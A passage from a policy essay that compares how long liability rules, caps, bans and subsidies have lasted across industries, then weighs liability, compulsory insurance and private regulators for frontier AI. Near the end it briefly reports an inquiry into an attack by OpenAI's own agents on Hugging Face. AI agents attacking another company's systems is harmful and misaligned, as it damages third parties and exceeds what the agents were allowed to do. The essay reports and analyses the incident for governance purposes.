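Hardly anyone defended the system as a whole. Judges asked Congress to replace it, President George W. Bush campaigned for reform, and in 2005 members of Congress proposed a $140 billion fund that would pay victims without requiring them to sue. Conservatives worried that the fund would cost more, and liberals worried that it would run out of money. Many trial lawyers opposed it outright.

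Companies were also divided. Nolette (2012), summarizing a book by the political scientist Jeb Barnes in *Review of Dust-Up*, explains that businesses with large legal risks wanted the fund, but those with small risks saw that they might pay more than before while their competitors paid less. The proposal failed, and Barnes later wrote that every other attempt to create a national fund failed too.

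Liability had political support from the lawyers who profited from it. White notes that law firms that had grown rich on asbestos cases became large contributors to political campaigns, including those of state judges. When Texas limited punitive damages in the 1990s, lawyers took their cases to Mississippi and other friendly states. Both states later tightened their rules on who could sue there, which narrowed liability but did not end it.

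### Superfund's liability and its tax

Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, after residents of Niagara Falls, New York, learned that their neighbourhood stood on a chemical dump. The EPA can order companies to clean up a contaminated site, or clean it up itself and bill them. The current owner may have to pay, and so may whoever owned the site at the time of the dumping, the companies that sent the waste, and the hauliers who chose the site.

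Liability under Superfund is strict and retroactive, so a company may have to pay for waste it dumped legally before 1980. It is usually "joint and several", which means the EPA can collect the whole cost from any one polluter. Suppose three companies filled a dump that will cost $30 million to clean up. If two have gone bankrupt, the third may owe the full $30 million, even if it sent only a tenth of the waste. The 1980 law could not deter earlier dumping, but it showed companies that obeying today's rules may not protect them later. The law also gives buyers of industrial land a reason to test the soil first.

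The law also taxed crude oil and certain chemicals to pay for cleaning up sites whose polluters had disappeared or gone bankrupt. Congress later added a tax on corporate income. When all these taxes expired at the end of 1995, Congress did not renew them. The fund ran down, and general taxpayers took over much of the cost. Congress eventually restored the tax on chemicals from July 2022 and the tax on oil from January 2023.

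The liability rules stayed in force throughout. Superfund's taxes, like the wind credit, had an end date, but ending the liability required a new law. Republicans tried and failed in 1995 to abolish much of the liability for old waste. One difficulty was that abolition would have rewarded companies that had stalled over those that had already paid. Congress did grant smaller requests, protecting lenders in 1996, scrap recyclers in 1999, and some small contributors of waste and buyers of land in 2002. Petroleum had been exempt from the start.

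### The August 2026 ruling on "forever chemicals"

In 2024 the EPA added PFOA and PFOS to Superfund's list of hazardous substances. Manufacturers had used these chemicals in products such as non-stick coatings and firefighting foam, and they hardly break down in nature. The law firm Kelley Drye's *PFOA and PFOS Are Upheld as CERCLA Hazardous Substances* (2026) calls them the first new substances the EPA designated since Superfund became law.

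The US Chamber of Commerce, the waste industry's trade association and other groups sued over the EPA's designation of PFAS as hazardous. *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA’s PFAS hazardous designation* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the waste companies complained that the rule unfairly exposed businesses to clean-up costs. The D.C. Circuit rejected all the groups' arguments on August 18, 2026.

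The challengers argued that the EPA had to show that a release of the chemicals "will" cause substantial danger, but the court replied that Congress had written "may", according to the law firm Nutter's *Environment & Energy Insights (August 2026)*. The challengers never disputed that the two chemicals themselves met the standard. They also attacked the EPA's cost estimates, but the court found these reasonable given the many steps between listing a substance and billing someone, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

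A month later the Fifth Circuit cancelled the EPA's solvent rule because the agency had not justified its restrictions on each use. The agency had less to prove under Superfund, since listing a substance does not ban anything and leaves who pays to be decided later. This made the listing easier to defend in court, but many organizations still don't know what they will owe. Westerling's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's Hazardous Substance Designation For PFOA, PFOS* reports that water utilities, which receive the chemicals in the water they treat, are as worried about liability as they were before the D.C. Circuit's ruling. They and the waste companies have asked Congress for an exemption, as lenders and recyclers did.

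### The nuclear industry's cap

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. Insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per plant, and a government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could destroy $7 billion of property. Companies told Congress that they would stay out of the business unless it limited their liability.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped total liability for any nuclear accident at $560 million. Private insurance would pay the first $60 million and the government the remaining $500 million. The act was meant to cover plants licensed over the next ten years, while insurers gained experience. Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently in March 2024, by 40 years to 2065. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978.

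The money now comes from the industry. Each plant carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident anywhere in the country costs more than that, the owners of all large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the total is roughly $16 billion. If the damage exceeds that, Congress has promised only to consider what else to do.

Pooling provides more money for victims than one bankrupt company could, but it weakens the link between an owner's carelessness and what it pays. After an accident that did $100 billion of damage, the owner of the damaged reactor would pay $166 million into the pool, and so would the owner of a perfectly run reactor across the country. The careless owner would also lose its plant, which may be the stronger deterrent.

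Pooling also gives every owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry created an institute whose inspectors visit and rate every plant, though fear of the public's reaction and of stricter federal rules was probably a stronger motive than the pool.

### Making the plant operator solely liable

Many other countries channel liability in the sense nuclear lawyers use. Under treaties signed in Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1963, the operator of a plant alone is liable for an accident, even if it was not at fault. Victims know whom to sue and needn't prove negligence, and dozens of suppliers don't each have to insure against the same accident. But victims can't sue a company that designed a bad reactor. American manufacturers who hoped to export reactors to Europe had pressed for this protection. In the United States, victims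 may sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance and the industry pool cover the claim, so the result is similar.

Japan holds a nuclear plant's operator liable for accidents, so the makers of the Fukushima reactors, General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, owed nothing to the victims of the 2011 accident. Japan sets no cap on that liability, but the plant's owner, Tepco, could not cover it from its own assets. Tepco has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, and could do so only because the state lent it money and took control of it in 2012.

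India tried to keep suppliers liable with a 2010 law that let the operator of a nuclear plant recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. Many Indians remembered the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people. American and French reactor makers objected to the law and built nothing in India. In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the law with one that leaves out that provision.

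### Compensation for vaccine injuries

In the early 1980s, American parents sued over brain damage they attributed to the whooping cough vaccine, a link that later research did not support. Two of the three domestic manufacturers stopped making the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

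Under a law Congress passed in 1986, people who believe that a routine childhood vaccine injured them must apply to a federal compensation program before they can sue. They don't have to prove fault. A vaccine tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented funds the program, which has paid out more than $5 billion. Applicants who are dissatisfied with the result can still sue, but the law bars many claims, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that they cannot sue over a defective design.

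Lawsuits against vaccine manufacturers helped create the compensation law that replaced such suits. The manufacturers at first united against any compensation scheme they would have to finance. Drawing on a study by Barnes and Thomas Burke, Bagenstos recounts in *Social Change Litigation as Just Another Political Tool* that the lawsuits threatened some manufacturers more than others. This split let Representative Henry Waxman assemble a coalition of injured families and some of the manufacturers. Uneven risk hindered asbestos reform, but Waxman had to satisfy only a handful of companies rather than thousands, and a small tax on each dose spread the cost so widely that few people had a reason to fight it. Bagenstos adds that vaccines were plainly a public good, whereas letting the asbestos companies off seemed unfair because they had hidden a danger.

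The vaccine tax gives manufacturers little incentive to compete on safety, because it is the same for a safer vaccine as for a riskier one. Federal licensing has to provide that incentive instead. Still, a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one in the 1990s.

Vaccine injury caused little political controversy for a long time after 1986. The recent challenge to the compensation program has come from critics of vaccines, not manufacturers. In July 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called the program broken and said he would fix it.

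### Immunity for gun makers

Starting in 1998, New Orleans, Chicago and other American cities sued gun makers for the costs of gun violence. One of their arguments was that the companies supplied dealers who armed criminals. Courts dismissed most of these cases. White predicted in 2004 that firearms litigation would stay small, partly because there were few manufacturers to sue and Congress might end it.

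Congress did so the next year, by 65 votes to 31 in the Senate and 283 to 144 in the House. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Gun making is a small industry compared with oil or chemicals, but millions of gun owners and the National Rifle Association supported the law.

The immunity has exceptions, including for defective guns and for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception against Remington, whose insurers agreed to pay $73 million in 2022. New York passed a law in 2021 intended to widen the same exception. A federal appeals court upheld that law in July 2025, a month after the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a lawsuit by Mexico against American gun companies.

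### Why caps are easier to win than repeal

Courts built asbestos liability case by case in dozens of states, so the industry had no single rule to repeal. Ending it would have taken a national law, and thousands of companies would have had to agree on a replacement and who should pay. Superfund shows that Congress can also create liability that is hard to repeal, if it sets no end date and some companies pay early.

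A cap or an exemption is easier for a legislature to pass. The nuclear, vaccine and gun industries each had few manufacturers, who could agree on what they wanted. Nuclear and vaccine companies could also threaten to stop making something the government needed.

| Regime | What companies won | Who has reason to defend the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asbestos lawsuits | Bankruptcy trusts, tighter rules in some states | Claimants, their lawyers, companies with little exposure |
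| Superfund | Exemptions for lenders, recyclers and others | Governments that would otherwise pay, companies that have already paid |
| Price-Anderson | A cap on total liability | Reactor owners and suppliers |
| Vaccine program | A fund that replaces most lawsuits | Manufacturers, public health officials |
| Gun law of 2005 | Immunity from most lawsuits over crimes | Gun makers, dealers and owners |

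Once Congress has capped an industry's liability, the industry defends the cap, and anyone who wants to restore full liability has to pass a new law over its opposition. This is partly why Price-Anderson has lasted nearly 70 years. Its survival is poor evidence that strict liability withstands industry pressure, because companies asked for the limit and have defended it ever since.

The nuclear case also complicates Callander's argument that governments should regulate before an industry becomes powerful. Congress passed Price-Anderson a few months before the first large American nuclear power plant started up, when the industry had almost no customers or profits. The companies got a liability cap because the government wanted the technology and they could refuse to build it.

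## Does the record show that channeling lasts longer?

The Price-Anderson Act has capped nuclear companies' liability for nearly 70 years, while Australia's carbon price lasted only two. Both are channeling rules, so the label alone says little about how long a rule will last. The argument that channeling outlasts prohibition has three premises:

1. Channeling creates firms that profit from the rule.
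2. Bans create no such firms.
3. Governments repeal a rule less often when firms profit from it.

If all three hold, channeling should last longer. Each is true of some rules and false of others.

### Whether channeling creates its own defenders

Channeling through subsidies and quotas often lasts longer than prohibition. Germany's guaranteed prices for renewable power gained the support of machinery makers and metalworkers, who helped defeat a proposed cut in 1997. The US quota on HFC refrigerants gave air-conditioning contractors a reason to oppose an exemption for supermarkets. But Australia's carbon price charged large emitters and ended before many firms had built anything that depended on it.

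Whether a firm supports a tax or opposes it can also depend on how long the firm expects it to last. The political scientists Maltzman and Shipan, describing a research project on the durability of laws, point out that a rational firm won't invest in complying with a law it expects Congress to rescind or revise. Suppose a $10 million machine would save a factory $2.5 million a year in pollution tax. An owner who expects the tax to last ten years buys the machine, and then wants the tax to stay because rivals with old machines must keep paying it. An owner who expects repeal in three years would save only $7.5 million, and so keeps the old machine and has good reason to campaign for repeal.

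### Whether bans leave nobody to defend them

No industry profits from the bans on human cloning, and a court overturned most of the 1989 asbestos ban before makers of substitutes had invested much in response to it. But the American limits on HFCs in new products are also prohibitions, and equipment makers that invested to meet the limits are fighting to keep them.

Hochman and Zilberman (2023), in *Policy Durability*, argue that mandatory standards can last longer than taxes. They imagine two parties that alternate in power, one of which cares more about the environment. Cleaner equipment costs money that its owner can't recover if the rule changes. A firm can respond to a tax by paying it and keeping its old equipment, but a standard forces it to buy the cleaner equipment now, after which it gains much less from repeal. Hochman and Zilberman therefore favor standards while clean technology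 is scarce, and taxes later, when more firms have alternatives and more of them support the policy.

This is a theoretical argument without data on how long real rules survived. According to the article, standards preserve more jobs than a tax but, under many conditions, drive more firms out of business. A standard usually leaves the industry something to sell, so the argument extends to a ban on one refrigerant, which manufacturers can replace with another, but not to a ban that ends a company's whole business.

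### Whether defenders can prevent repeal

Large refiners that had already paid to remove lead from petrol helped stop the Reagan administration from loosening the lead limits. Companies that had already paid for Superfund clean-ups made it awkward for Congress to excuse companies that had delayed theirs.

The Inflation Reduction Act is the clearest case against the premise that channeling lasts longer. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, credits the act with mobilizing more than $300 billion of clean energy investment, yet Congress cut its largest credits within three years. Spain also cut the payments it had promised to thousands of solar investors. Rules can also last without firms that profit from them. The ban on PCBs has survived for half a century, and Congress has renewed its ban on funding embryo research every year since 1996.

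### What the statistical studies measured

Political scientists have measured how long American laws and programs last, but none of the main studies compares bans with channeling.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 federal programs set up between 1971 and 2003. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that they found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, which rose when control of Congress changed parties. Their data came from a government catalogue of assistance programs, so the study covers public money but not bans.

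The catalogue also omits tax breaks. Haselswerdt's *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* adds them, comparing 132 tax breaks with 1,953 other programs. After ten years, a tax break was 4.3 times more likely to be eliminated than another program, with political and economic conditions held equal. Tax breaks and spending programs both channel, so this is a large difference between two forms of channeling. Haselswerdt also found that tax breaks for corporations were more vulnerable than those for individuals, which is a difficulty for an argument that relies on companies to defend channeling. One possible reason for the overall gap is that the officials who run a spending program defend it, while Treasury officials often dislike tax breaks.

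Repeal of a major law is much rarer. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 cases from 1877 to 2012, about 1.3 per two-year Congress. No official list exists, so they searched old newspapers and reference books. They then estimated what makes repeal more likely using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live.

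Party politics mattered most. Repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had recently returned to power after a long time in the minority. Republicans were in that position in 1995, and the model estimates that a typical increase in their unity (one standard deviation) would have roughly tripled the chance of repeal, according to the two researchers' summary, *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, but this is weak evidence against channeling because most tax laws exist to raise money or to cut taxes, not to make firms safer. The count also leaves out laws that expire or that courts strike down, so it would miss the end of Superfund's taxes and the loss of the 1989 asbestos ban.

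Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied when Congress amends significant laws. They found that laws go unamended longer when a strong, unified coalition passes them, and are amended sooner when different parties control the branches of government or the House and Senate disagree. But amendments can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so by this measure a safety law that Congress tightens every few years is less durable than one it leaves unchanged.

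Two of the energy laws also do not fit the pattern. Democrats controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency when they passed the Inflation Reduction Act, and Congress cut it three years later. A Democratic House, a Republican Senate and President Trump agreed on the HFC quota in 2020, and it is intact. Patashnik and Zelizer give a similar warning about the 1986 tax reform. Republicans kept the White House in 1988, but the new president, George H. W. Bush, pushed for new corporate tax breaks even though he had been vice president when the reform passed.

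Speech regulation offers a closer, though still rough, comparison. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) sorts countries' rules on misinformation into six models. Courts struck down India's rule for a government fact-checking unit and Mongolia's criminal ban on false information, but no court had invalidated any of the study's examples of rules on how online platforms run their systems. However, laws that let officials decide what is true raise constitutional objections that a ban on a solvent does not, and one such law, Singapore's, remains in force.

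### Thirteen rules compared

| Rule | Instrument | Legal basis | Substitute | Organized defenders | Still law? | As strict? | Still changes behavior? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFC controls | Phase-down ending in a ban | Treaty, statutes | Yes | Makers of substitutes | Yes | Stricter | Yes, despite some cheating |
| US HFC quota | Phase-down | Statute | For most uses | Equipment makers, contractors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
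| US HFC product limits | Ban | Agency rule | Yes | Equipment makers, contractors | Yes | Weaker since 2026 | Less than before |
| US asbestos ban of 1989 | Ban | Agency rule | For many uses | Few | Mostly cancelled | No | Very little |
| US asbestos liability | Liability | Court rulings | For many uses | Lawyers, claimants | Yes | Narrower | Yes |
| US PCB ban | Ban | Statute | Yes | Few | Yes | Yes | Yes |
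| German nuclear closures | Ban | Statute | Yes | Parties, campaigners | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU 2035 car limit | Near-total ban | EU law | Yes | Campaigners, some governments | Yes | Yes, but cuts are under negotiation | Yes |
| US sulfur allowances | Tradable allowances | Statute | Yes | Few | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australian carbon price | Charge on emissions | Statute | For some uses | Few | Repealed | No | No |
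| Inflation Reduction Act credits | Conditional subsidy | Tax statute | Yes | Clean energy companies | In part | No | In part |
| NIH gene-splicing rules | Grant condition | Agency terms | Safer methods | Universities | Yes | Much weaker | Yes, mildly |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Ban | Treaty | In part | Governments | Yes | Yes | In most countries, as far as anyone knows |

The table has six bans and six channeling rules, excluding the CFC controls, which began as channeling and ended as a ban. Five of the bans are still law, compared with four of the channeling rules and some of the Inflation Reduction Act's credits. Four of the bans are as strict as they were, compared with two of the channeling rules. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so the totals aren't survival rates. But they don't support the idea that channeling lasts longer.

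### How the choice of cases can mislead

Even a complete count could mislead, because governments don't choose between bans and channeling at random. Suppose the two designs are equally durable, each surviving in 90% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. If governments use channeling in 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones, and bans in 20 easy cases and 80 hard ones, channeling would survive in 80% of its cases and bans in only 50%.

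| Design | Survivors in easy cases | Survivors in hard cases | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Channeling | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 of 100 |
| Bans | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 50 of 100 |

Channeling appears to be 30 percentage points more durable, although the choice of design made no difference in any case.

The bias could favor either side. Governments may ban a product because it is very dangerous and its makers won't change, which would make bans look fragile. But they also ban things that hardly anyone sells, which makes bans look strong. Monsanto had already stopped making PCBs when the ban on manufacture took effect, and the 2024 asbestos ban covered the last few remaining uses.

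Famous failures also distort our view of how long policies last. Jordan and Moore note in *The Quest for Durability* that governments have cut back climate policies in Canada, Australia, the United States, Spain and Germany, but a list of cutbacks doesn't show how many policies survived. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government looked for changes in both directions across 37 jurisdictions and found that climate policies had moved closer to best practice in 82 instances and weakened in 42.

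One way to reduce these biases is to compare rules that governments applied to the same product.

- **HFCs:** the quota, which Congress wrote, held while the EPA's product limits weakened.
- **Asbestos:** liability outlasted the 1989 ban.
- **German nuclear power:** the Constitutional Court struck down the tax on reactor fuel but upheld most of the closures.
- **Swedish nuclear power:** parliament gave up both the phase-out and the tax on reactors.
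- **Methylene chloride:** the Fifth Circuit cancelled 40 prohibitions and the controls on 13 permitted uses in the same ruling.

Channeling did better twice, the ban did better once, and neither had the advantage in the other two.

Close votes allow a more rigorous comparison, because a measure that wins 51% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49%. Among more than 800 state policies that Americans voted on in close referendums since 1900, passing made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. This suggests that enacting a rule has lasting effects, but it doesn't show whether a ban would have lasted longer than a tax on the same thing.

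### Weak rules that last and short bans that work

A rule may survive because it requires little, as the EU's carbon market may have done while its price was very low. A law can also survive by losing its most demanding parts. Scheffler (2024) describes the "ghosts" of the Affordable Care Act, important provisions that Congress or the courts repealed or cut back, some before they took effect. The act would still count as a success in a study that measured only whether laws remained in force.

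A policy may have to lose some strictness to survive. Jordan, in *The durability–flexibility dialectic*, finds that the EU has managed the tension between lasting and flexible policy by repeatedly adjusting different elements, such as its goals, programmes and instruments. But a measure of strictness doesn't show why a rule was loosened, so the NIH's loosening of its rules in response to new evidence on gene splicing counts the same as a concession to industry.

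A policy's survival is also weak evidence that it works. Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) looked for large falls in emissions that followed climate policies introduced between 1998 and 2022. They found only 63 successful cases, with an average reduction of 19%, according to Energy Monitor's *Many climate policies falling short on emissions reductions*. Well-designed policy mixes that included taxes or price incentives were important to these successes. This supports channeling as a way to cut emissions, but it doesn't show that such policies last.

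A short-lived ban can achieve more than a durable tax. Suppose a ban cuts pollution by 1,000 tonnes a year but lasts only three years, while a tax cuts it by 100 tonnes a year for 20 years. The ban prevents 3,000 tonnes and the tax 2,000. If some firms bought cleaner equipment under the ban and keep using it, saving 200 tonnes a year for the other 17 years, the ban prevents another 3,400. But if firms expect the ban to end, they may instead close temporarily or stockpile before it starts, and then little of the benefit will last.

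Biologists' voluntary pause on some gene-splicing experiments lasted less than a year, but it gave them time to agree on precautions before the work resumed. The EU's halt on approving GM crops ended in 2004, and European farmers still grow only one such crop commercially, though this is partly because of national bans and public hostility rather than the halt itself.

### Factors that fit the cases better

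A rule's legal basis explains its survival better than the choice of instrument does. Congress wrote both the PCB ban and the HFC quota, and both have lasted. The EPA's 1989 asbestos ban and its 2024 solvent rule were easier to attack because a court could reject the agency's evidence. Presidents cancelled the rules on low-carbon materials and DNA screening within a few years. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance, similarly concludes that people's rights to challenge automated decisions came slowly but lasted when they were in statutes, and came quickly but were easy to revoke when they were in administrative policies.

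Putting a rule in statute does not guarantee that it will last. Australia's parliament repealed its carbon price after one election, and *Between Niti and Nyaya* notes that the EU postponed some of its statutory duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027. A rule's durability depends on how many people must agree to undo it. A simple majority in the Senate can undo a US budget measure, while a treaty ban may outlast dozens of governments because each would have to withdraw separately.

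Substitutes help explain whether a rule stays strict, but only if the firms selling them have political influence. The makers of CFC replacements had that influence. Chinese electric car makers have much less of it in Brussels, and the EU is weakening its 2035 limit even though electric cars are a good substitute. Irreversible decisions can also keep a rule strict, even when no firm profits from defending it, as happened when German power companies began dismantling their reactors.

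How easily violations can be detected mostly affects whether people obey a rule, rather than whether the rule lasts. Germany's ban on nuclear power works because nobody can hide a running reactor. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons program for years while the treaty banning such weapons remained in force. Channeling has the same weakness, since a factory can evade a tax on emissions that nobody measures.

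The effect of having supporters is harder to separate from the effect of the instrument. If subsidies last because they create supporters, comparing only policies with equally strong supporters would hide that advantage. The instrument also affects how opponents can attack a policy, since an agency's ban is more exposed to lawsuits and a subsidy is more exposed to budget bills.

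## Channeling designs for frontier AI

Most proposals for channeling frontier AI use a policy instrument that governments have already tried on another industry, so its record there gives some idea of what would keep it in force. But the few companies the rules would restrain are among the richest in the world, and a worst-case accident could cost more than any of them is worth.

### Lawsuits over AI harms

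Victims and states can already sue AI developers under general law. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for different ages and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

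Those suits concern harm to ChatGPT's own users. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, the hospital would usually have to prove that the developer was negligent, and courts have hardly begun to decide how much care a developer owes to strangers.

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective ones. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their systems if the developers published details of how their models work. Either bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

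The European Union has already rewritten its general law on defective products to cover software, including AI, for products sold from December 9, 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless.

A 2024 proposal by Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, goes further by combining strict liability for the most dangerous AI development with punitive damages for near misses. Suppose a company worth $50 billion trains a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million. The company can't lose more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 million, and liability gives it no reason to prevent the other $95 million. Now suppose a small accident of the same kind is 100 times as likely, a 1% chance. If a court would add $9.5 billion in punitive damages after the small accident, the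 company's expected loss would rise by the missing $95 million, and it could afford to pay the damages.

American law makes such an award difficult. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, Weil's award would be 950 times that. A statute could allow punitive damages for less serious conduct, but perhaps could not remove the limit on their size, which the Court derives from the Constitution.

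The method also works only if a near miss happens first and the victim sues. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes an inquiry into an attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A court might treat such an attack as a near miss, but only if Hugging Face sued.

### Disasters larger than any company

Whether developers could pay for a disaster depends on its size. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much, but many startups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors who had just seen the disaster. Both companies have grown many times over since Trout collected these figures, so they are probably better able to pay now.

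Trout had expected inability to pay to be the main weakness of liability but concluded that other problems matter more. One is the race among AI developers. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. Another is that safety research is expensive and rivals can copy the results. Startup founders also tend to be overconfident, and the developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

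In a large enough disaster, no developer could pay for most of the damage, and if the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Trout argues that precautions against insurable disasters should also reduce the risk of uninsurable ones, to the extent that the two are related. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which can be small or large, but less so for failures that appear only once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

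Asbestos liability lasted partly because thousands of companies could not agree on what should replace it. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and the government badly wants what they make. In this it looks more like nuclear power, where companies obtained a cap on their liability. Strict liability for AI would probably face pressure for a similar cap.

### The September 2026 argument over lawsuits and rules

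In September 2026, some opponents of AI regulation were proposing to replace it with liability. Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor, criticized regulation in an interview and argued that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, promoted the interview online.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed about liability but rejected the conclusion. His *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) points out that commercial aviation has, and needs, both liability and regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that cars, drugs and financial services also have government standards, checks and incident investigations alongside lawsuits. The investor Mark Cuban asked who could be trusted to write new liability laws or adapt existing ones to AI.

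Hawley had put the same idea to Marcus at a Senate hearing in May 2023. He argued that agencies usually get captured by the industries they regulate, and asked why not let people sue instead. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps, for example on misinformation produced in bulk. According to Marcus, Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

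The asbestos cases support Marcus's point about speed, since people kept inhaling the dust for decades before the lawsuits began. Regulation can also make lawsuits easier to win, because a court can compare what a company did with what the rules required. Developers who offer to accept liability in place of regulation risk little unless the offer comes with a statute, because most victims would otherwise still have to prove negligence in a field with few agreed standards of care.

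### When insurers make good regulators

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay a yearly premium for a distant risk. An insurer that might have to pay $2 billion has good reason to inspect a developer and to refuse cover if it finds poor precautions. But insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else will pay for the accident. Trout compares past cases to find out when insurance makes companies more careful overall.

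| What helps | Why | Does frontier AI have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few large customers | Inspecting each one is worth the cost | Yes |
| Clear, strict liability | The insurer has less to gain from legal manoeuvres and more from preventing harm | Mostly not |
| Very large possible losses | The insurer has to study the risk before any claims arrive | Yes, but ordinary policies exclude many of them |
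| Dangers that insurers have at least identified | They priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but the attacks of September 11, 2001 took them by surprise | In part |
| A specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own | It knows the industry, and the customers share the savings from fewer accidents | Not for catastrophes |
| Little competition between insurers | Rivals can't copy its safety work and undercut its prices | Not yet |

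Existing policies almost certainly exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, warlike acts and nuclear harm. Insurers are also starting to add exclusions for AI. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might cover several hundred million dollars of catastrophic risk for a premium of 6 to 10% of the maximum payout, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. Most would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

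Trout therefore proposes a narrow mandate. Only the leading developers would have to buy insurance, and each would need about $2 billion or more of cover, limited to named catastrophes. They could not use a captive, an insurer that a company sets up to cover only itself, because the largest developers would then change nothing. If the developers did not create a mutual, the government could force insurers to form a pool. Trout expects much less from a broad mandate requiring many businesses to carry $100 million of cover, because insurers would compete on price and most would wait for claims instead of studying the risk.

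Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell careful developers from careless ones, because insurers have struggled to do so in cybersecurity. Trout replies that an insurer can still require particular precautions, as many cyber insurers require a second login step. It can also charge a company more for deploying its models more widely, which might slow the race even if it did not make anyone more careful. The reply is reasonable for precautions that experts already know to work, but frontier AI has few of those. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the answer, although the company did not fund the research.

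The nuclear insurance system has lasted since 1957 because reactor owners could not get the liability cap without it. An AI developer can train a model without insurance, so this scheme depends on a legislature requiring it. A mutual insurer with its own staff and reserves might then defend the requirement. It might also lobby for less liability to reduce its claims, though Trout cites a study that found insurers had surprisingly little influence on the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s.

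### Private regulators that compete

Officials know much less about frontier models than the companies that build them, which makes detailed rules hard to write. If the companies write the rules themselves, the public has no say in how much risk to accept. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, offers "regulatory markets" as a way out, an idea that Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It has four steps:

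1. The government sets a result. A model might have to leave terrorists no better able to make a biological weapon than they already are with other tools.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which turn that result into tests and rules.
3. Each developer must hire one of them and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the results, and suspends any regulator whose methods fail to achieve them.

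Competition is meant to attract money and talent to inventing better tests. The closest existing example is FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But FINRA has no competitors, and some scholars think it has become much like a government agency.

A private regulator is open to capture because developers pay its fees and it can win customers by being lenient. Hadfield argues that a lenient regulator risks its licence and therefore its whole business. Public regulators are also open to capture, through campaign money and the prospect of industry jobs, and Hadfield thinks private ones would probably do no worse.

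That answer works best where failures show up quickly, as they would in the accident rate of driverless cars. If the danger is a rare catastrophe, a lenient regulator may look as good as a strict one for years. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top marks to risky mortgage securities whose issuers paid for the ratings. With so few frontier developers, a regulator might also have only two or three customers, and losing one would hurt it more than a small chance of losing its licence.

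Evaluators already depend on the companies they examine. According to Stan, the non-profit METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. It also worked with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary private regulation, with legal protection as the incentive to join. A developer that passed a yearly audit by a licensed private body could not be sued over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw the protection, and the government could withdraw the private body's licence.

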